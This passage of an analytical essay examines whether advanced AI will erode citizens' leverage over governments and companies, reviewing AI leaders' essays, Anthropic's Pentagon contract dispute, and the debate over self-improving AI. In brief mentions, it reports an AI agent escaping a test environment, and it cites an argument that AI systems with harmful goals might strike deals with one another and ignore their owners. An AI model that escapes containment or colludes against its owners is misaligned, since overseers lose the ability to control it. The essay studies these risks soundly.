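After 20 years, people in the generous country still get more from their government, but the frugal country has more than twice the income. If the frugal country can use that income to threaten its neighbor or outbid it for energy and chips, the generous country will be under pressure to cut what it gives its people. Otherwise, the generous country can accept slower growth. Small welfare states survive beside much larger powers today, partly because alliances make attacking them risky.

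Competition among firms protects people as customers, because companies need their money, but harms them as workers once their wages are just a cost. A supermarket that replaces its cashiers and lowers its prices pleases shoppers, but it pushes the supermarket across the road to do the same.

Agreements can rule out some harmful forms of competition. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed to tax large companies' profits at 15% or more, so that governments would stop undercutting one another. The United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its own companies, which include most of the leading AI firms.

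Governments could also give towns a reason to compete for residents by paying citizens an income they keep when they move within the country. If a national fund paid every citizen $10,000 a year, a town that attracted 1,000 new residents would gain $10 million in local income, and even jobless families would be welcome in more places. This would give people leverage over towns but not over the national government, which would save $10,000 a year for every citizen who gave up the payment by moving abroad.

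## How do leaders of AI companies expect AI to strengthen democracy?

Even if competition doesn't make AI companies share power, their leaders might choose to. Several of them have published essays on how AI could give ordinary people more power. Some of that power is only power as a consumer. A woman who uses AI to write her will can do more for herself, but she gains power as a citizen only if AI helps her make a government or company do something it would rather not do.

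### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might defeat most diseases within a decade, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy. He argued that politics is a contest in which AI can help either side, and that it may help dictators more because it improves propaganda and surveillance.

Amodei therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get powerful AI first. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would eventually do better to stop competing with it. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

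People living under dictators would gain power through information. A dictator survives partly because people who hate him don't know how many others do too. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 2000. This would give people power as citizens, not only as consumers, but it depends on more than good advice. Milošević fell partly because the police mostly stood aside when crowds stormed parliament, and armed robots might not have stood aside.

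In democracies, Amodei hopes AI can help judges decide similar cases consistently, watch for violations of people's rights and help citizens find common ground. It could also tell people about every public benefit they are entitled to and help them claim it. He admits these ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

Better services don't give people control over the government that provides them. Suppose a family misses out on $3,000 a year in benefits because the forms are confusing. An AI adviser could help them claim the full amount, but if the legislature then cut the benefit to $1,000, the adviser could only help them claim $1,000. Amodei argues that good services increase respect for democratic government. That may persuade more people to vote, but it doesn't give officials more reason to fear their votes. Using AI to monitor whether the government respects people's rights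 comes closer to giving them control. If the AI found that police had unlawfully searched 400 people, those people could sue, as long as the police couldn't switch off the monitor and a court would hear the case.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still supported the coalition but paid much more attention to how its members might abuse AI. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, behind China's Communist Party but ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centers and AI companies themselves. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but a government might get around those safeguards with AI tools because they need so few operators.

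| Tool | How a government could abuse it | Limit Amodei proposes for democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | List everyone who disagrees with it | Never use it on the country's own people |
| Mass propaganda | Use an AI that has known someone for years to shape her opinions | Never use it on the country's own people |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Suppress dissent with drones that never refuse an order | Proceed cautiously, and don't let a handful of people control a drone army |
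| Strategic advice | Plan how to seize and keep power | Scrutinize it closely and add safeguards |

Existing law may not be enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. The US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks the government could probably legally record every conversation in public places. Until now, such recordings would have been of little use because people had to listen to them. If a city's recordings came to 1 million hours a day, the police would need 125,000 people, each listening for eight hours a day. AI could transcribe everything and work out who was loyal to the government. Amodei would support a new law or even a constitutional amendment to prevent this.

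Amodei's 2024 essay treated the loss of work mainly as a question of income and meaning. In his 2026 essay, he also accepts the pessimists' central claim, that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. Without the leverage this need gives people, he writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working".

Amodei's remedies include taxes on AI wealth, more philanthropy and companies that stay out of partisan politics. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Taxes and philanthropy would both give people money, but only taxes would give them a claim they could defend by voting. Amodei also calls the public backlash against AI unfocused and says bans on data centers miss the real problem. He may be right about the problem, but blocking data centers is one of the few forms of leverage voters have over AI companies.

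### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic soon had to decide whether to keep to two of these limits. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, using the appeals court's opinion:

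- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- **February 24:** Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused two days later.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk.
- **March 6:** The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

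The word "lawful" mattered because of the gap in the law that Amodei had described in January. If recording every public conversation is legal, a contract that allows any lawful use would let the Pentagon analyze the recordings with Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers against it. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2 to 1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

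The dispute is good evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, since Anthropic gave up an important customer to keep its limits. It also suggests that a company's refusal is a weak substitute for a soldier's, because a government that loses one AI supplier can turn to another, but has nobody else to send if its whole army refuses to fire on protesters. Even if four of the five companies selling suitable AI refused, the government could still buy from the fifth.

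The Pentagon's defenders can fairly object that voters elect the government but not Anthropic. If the company could decide how the military uses AI, citizens might only exchange one unaccountable power for another. Anthropic can reply that it only refused to sell its product for two purposes and left Congress free to decide. A law against AI mass surveillance would address both sides' concerns better than a contract, because it would apply to every supplier and voters could demand it from their representatives.

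### Would a coalition's lead be safe for its own citizens?

Amodei's coalition would give the strongest AI to the governments that already have the most power over their citizens. Software that finds foreign spies can also find strike organizers. The dispute makes this danger more concrete because a leading democracy punished a company that wanted to rule out domestic surveillance.

For a lasting lead to protect democracy, the leading country must also stay democratic. If it had even a 2% chance each year of sliding into authoritarian rule, it would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so within 20 years. By then, other countries might be too weak to help its people.

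Amodei argues that democracies need powerful AI because only comparable AI could stop another country's drones or cyberattacks. He adds that each generation of AI can help build the next, so an autocracy that got ahead might stay ahead. This is a strong reason for democracies not to fall behind, but a weaker one for seeking a permanent lead. AI that helps build its successors could also give a government the same runaway advantage over its own citizens.

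He doesn't think an even balance of power would be enough, because countries with equally strong AI could each still repress their own people. His plan therefore relies as much on limits within democracies as on their lead over other countries. The Pentagon has so far rejected the limits Anthropic tried to set by contract.

### Giving everyone a powerful AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, puts more weight on spreading AI widely. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he proposed that developers first make AI reliably do what people want over the long term, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He expects it to eventually cost little more than the electricity it uses. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise to work toward a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, and they want an international organization that could slow AI development when necessary.

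Cheap AI makes everyone more capable but doesn't make them equal. *Altman blog on post-AGI world* asks how a friendly AI would protect its owner from a much more powerful AI that wanted the owner's resources. If AI multiplies both sides' abilities equally, as in a lawsuit, the stronger side stays just as far ahead.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that democratic processes, and not just AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI, which would give people power as citizens. OpenAI had already argued for this in 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*, where it admitted that it didn't know how to design such a process. Neither of the 2026 texts describes one. *Our principles* also warns that, to make society more resilient, OpenAI may sometimes have to give people less power. The company promises to be transparent about changes to its principles but doesn't offer the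 public a vote on them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks wide access would make superintelligence safe. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argued that safety should rest on a balance of power. People don't all share values, so a single central AI would favor some groups over others, according to Huxiu's summary in *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026). He argued that if everyone had a superintelligence, people could check one another. He added that absolute rulers, however enlightened, have not historically kept people safe.

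This would make people more powerful as citizens only if they controlled their own AI. Huxiu points out that personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure, which favors large companies and could make platforms even more centralized. If a billion people's assistants ran in Meta's data centers, Meta could change every one of them. Open-weight models would reduce this danger, and Zuckerberg's essay supports them. But *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg had warned a year earlier that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

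Dean Ball, who writes for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, doubts that decentralization is enough. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, on OpenAI's blog, Ball (2026) makes much the same case as Drago and Laine and warns that people could lose power even while they continue to vote. He gives his own views, not the company's.

Ball draws on the founders of the United States, who divided power so that ambitious people would hold one another back. He wants to prevent any single actor or small group from dominating AI, and he wants laws to favor individuals and small organizations. He thinks someone should be responsible for any AI action that could seriously harm bystanders, but that people should often be able to use AI anonymously. He acknowledges that these principles conflict and that his team has more questions than answers.

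A balance of power protects citizens only if some of the powerful actors are accountable to them. A president, a general and three AI companies might check one another for decades while agreeing to ignore everyone else. The American founders could rely on each branch of government needing many people to carry out its decisions. Ball would have to find something else that makes powerful actors depend on citizens when machines carry out those decisions.

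### A proposal to limit how capable AI becomes

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that leading AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

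OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

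Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That judgment is harsh for an opening proposal, but no company can break the agreement until someone sets a limit. OpenAI can point to September, when it says it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment.

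Even a strict limit on AI capabilities would preserve only some kinds of leverage. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This could help prevent the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which even the people in charge lose control. But AI only has to match human workers to replace them, so a limit set above human ability wouldn't protect their bargaining power.

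OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but an agreement among companies would leave that decision with the companies. Citizens would gain control if legislatures set the limit and inspectors could enforce it.

### Do the authors' interests discredit their arguments?

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and the same is true of the other leaders, because each one's plan suits his company. Amodei's proposed ban on selling chips to China would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Altman's plan for cheap intelligence requires the data centers OpenAI is building. Zuckerberg's personal assistants could reach people through Meta's messaging apps and smart glasses.

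Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence than an essay, though an argument can be right even if its author profits from it. Anthropic's refusal counts in Amodei's favor, as does his warning that AI companies could manipulate their own users. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for advanced AI. A month earlier, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* had described him as opposing government regulation of AI.

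OpenAI's executives have also been active in politics. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's April policy paper was a real improvement on its earlier ones and had some good ideas, including audits and incident reports. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political group that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman, who later signed the proposal for limits, is one of the group's major donors. If the group helps defeat candidates who would write such limits into law, voters will have less say over AI than the proposal he signed is meant to give them.

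## Where exactly do optimists and pessimists disagree?

Amodei hopes AI will strengthen democracy, but he agrees with the pessimists that democracy depends on the economy's need for people. The two camps share premises like this one, so their disagreements are clearest where they have answered each other directly. The most detailed exchange is between Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, and the AI Futures Project, which expects the change to happen much faster.

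### An argument about self-improving AI

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project in 2025. He rejected six of their claims and called self-improvement the "key point of disagreement". He expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to get past the barriers that slow other technologies. It might, for example, influence officials to cut red tape.

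Alexander also thinks the boldest users of a technology set its pace, not the most cautious ones. He thinks AI matters mainly because AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt it. If he is right, citizens could lose most of their leverage even if hospitals take 20 years to adopt AI, because a government might have AI officials and soldiers long before then.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander mostly doesn't address their argument. They say they had written little about self-improvement because their argument doesn't depend on it. The main barriers lie outside the AI, they argue, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that doubled its abilities overnight would still have to wait for a city council to vote on a contract. Alexander would answer that a capable enough AI could influence the council.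 Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, which suggests that it matters more to their case than they claim.

The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI today. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the survey in which only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures could be right, since clinical decisions include much more than diagnosis, but they suggest very different levels of use.

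Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a coherent middle ground between their view and AI 2027. But they say their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a person can accept one without the other. For example, someone might expect office jobs to change slowly and still fear that police will soon use AI to watch every street.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 authors set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology, and people whose tasks it automates will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their "normal technology"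 view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

Much of the disagreement about jobs is about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build it solely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. It also treats benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, as a more reliable sign of how close that automation is.

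Both sides want independent audits of advanced AI, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that today's AI shouldn't control weapons, data centers or government decisions. These measures would help voters find out what AI companies are doing and help keep people in charge of public decisions. But none of the measures would give workers an income or bargaining power after strong AGI arrived.

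### Is AI already improving itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that their framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward self-improvement. So both sides now treat self-improvement as something to test.

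The best evidence that AI self-improvement has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation could put full self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

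AI has done worse at coming up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to match a training method that human researchers had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the method's gains. Kapoor and his co-authors report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote for them.

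These results are compatible with METR's, because AI could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments faster while people still supply most of the new ideas. Ideas would then be the bottleneck, and progress would stop accelerating unless AI got better at producing them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so people may not keep their advantage in producing ideas for long.

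### Disputes about facts

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. For citizens, the direction determines whether they eventually lose their economic leverage, and the speed determines how long they have to replace it. Pessimists need to be right about the direction, though not necessarily about the speed, and their case also requires progress to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes implicitly.

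The table sets out three factual disputes and some evidence that could help to settle them.

| Question | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI take over work? | Voters, unions and courts have time to respond | People lose leverage before they have other protection | Whether AI starts producing new research ideas |
| Can machines do all bottleneck work? | Some workers can still stop production | Strikes no longer hurt, even if wages stay high | How much employers can produce during a strike |
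| Does AI make defense easier than attack? | Citizens can protect themselves cheaply | Citizens need a powerful protector, who may exploit them | Whether small clinics and towns suffer more break-ins |

Whether machines can do all bottleneck work matters even if AI spreads slowly. If they can, as Restrepo assumes, a slow spread only delays workers' loss of leverage.

The two sides often have different attackers in mind when they discuss defense. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss people who misuse AI, such as a criminal who sends fake emails, and propose stopping them with filters and better security. Alexander worries about AI that has harmful goals of its own, and compares it to a foreign intelligence service that ordinary precautions won't stop. He argues that if the attacker's and the defender's AI both had such goals, they might make a deal with each other and ignore their owners. Success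 against email fraud is weak evidence that defenses would work against such AI, though it does matter for citizens who mainly fear criminals or their own government.

### The shell game

The hopeful accounts have a weakness even if AI spreads slowly, because they rely on institutions that AI may also weaken. An economist may say that when wages collapse, the state will tax AI companies and share out the money. A political scientist may say that businesses or public opinion will make the state do this even once it no longer needs workers. But businesses may no longer need the public either, and AI may increasingly shape public opinion.

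Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls such answers "shell games" because experts see the problem in their own field but trust another field to solve it. Each answer may be reasonable if everything else stays the same, but AI could weaken citizens' leverage through the economy, the state and culture all at once.

For example, an accountant might lose her job and live on a state payment that continues because legislators fear voters. Voters would learn of a planned cut from a newspaper, but the newspaper depends on subscriptions that people like her could no longer afford.

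Irwin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own proposal, a token tax, which they say legislatures must pass before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. Acting early would make the tax easier to pass, but a government that later lost that incentive could still repeal it.

Culture may be an especially unreliable safeguard. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognize when they have lost money or political power, but may not notice a cultural loss. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI changed it, they would feel they had simply changed their own minds. They wouldn't boycott a company or vote out a government over a loss they didn't feel. This is hard to test, but in an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot barely moved opinion on one economic policy, which suggests that such a change would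 at least be slow. However, a policy opinion is much narrower than a person's idea of a good life, and people may use chatbots for decades.

### Can weak safeguards support one another?

Optimists can reply that interdependent safeguards can also strengthen one another, so none of them has to be strong enough on its own. For example, a union can pay for a lawsuit that protects the right to picket. The picket may win public support, and the voters it persuades may elect legislators who give the courts more money.

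*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly treats the people, the state, companies and AI as four powers that can check one another. People can check the state by voting, protesting or refusing to convict when they serve on juries. The paper also recommends rules under which emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a set date, so that temporary powers don't become permanent. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer defenses spread across society to a single point of control.

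Having many safeguards helps much less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose elections, courts, unions, public ownership of AI companies and private AI assistants each have a 50% chance of failing to protect citizens. If they fail independently, all five fail about 3% of the time.

Now suppose that rapid full automation has a 40% chance of happening and would raise each safeguard's chance of failure to 90%. To keep the average at 50%, each must fail about 23% of the time without rapid automation. All five then fail together about 24% of the time, nearly eight times as often as before. These numbers are invented only to show the effect of a common cause.

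| Outcome | Safeguards fail independently | Rapid automation is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five hold | 3% | 16% |
| Some hold and some fail | 94% | 60% |
| All five fail | 3% | 24% |

The common cause also makes it more likely that all five safeguards will hold at once, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Examining each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because each still fails half the time.

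In this example, adding a sixth safeguard of the same kind only lowers the chance that all of them fail from 24% to 21%. Adding one that fails half the time, whether or not rapid automation happens, lowers it to 12%. It would take seven extra safeguards of the original kind to lower it that much.

The optimists' reply also has some merit here. If the safeguards supported one another well enough that each failed 70% of the time under rapid automation instead of 90%, all five would fail only about 7% of the time. But one surviving safeguard may not be enough. A private AI assistant could explain a citizen's rights perfectly and still be of little use to her if no court would enforce them.

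### Disputes about values

Better evidence could settle many factual disputes, but it wouldn't settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of AI with harmful goals speculative, because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander replies that uncertainty is no reason to act as if everything were safe. He points out that in early 2020, some people discounted the risk of a Covid pandemic because the prediction relied on unproven assumptions. The same disagreement applies to citizens' leverage, because a government that waits for proof that citizens are losing leverage may act too late.

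People also disagree about whether a comfortable life without control would be acceptable. Suppose AI could run a city's buses with fewer delays and save $10 million a year, but only if residents could never change the routes again. Someone who only wants to get to work on time might accept, but someone who thinks residents should govern their own city might refuse, even knowing that the buses would be worse without the AI.

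Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of control as harm even when people stay comfortable. A defender of the bus deal could reply that people already let doctors and pilots make decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, likewise argues that deferring to AI isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one if it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads her to make judgments that aren't truly her own. But unlike patients, who can change doctors, the residents in the bus deal have given up the right to change their minds.

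Narayanan and Kapoor state their position more clearly than many optimists. Their original essay for the Knight Institute calls AI a tool that people "can and should" control, which is both a factual claim and a value judgment. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, similarly concludes that their view rests mostly on a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people involved even when it is tempting to leave them out.

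This dispute is partly about facts, because many people want control mainly to protect their comfort and might give up control if they were sure the comfort would last. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people without leverage would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Anyone who accepts comfort without control therefore needs a reason to expect that goodwill to continue. But even a perfect guarantee of comfort wouldn't satisfy people who value self-government for its own sake.
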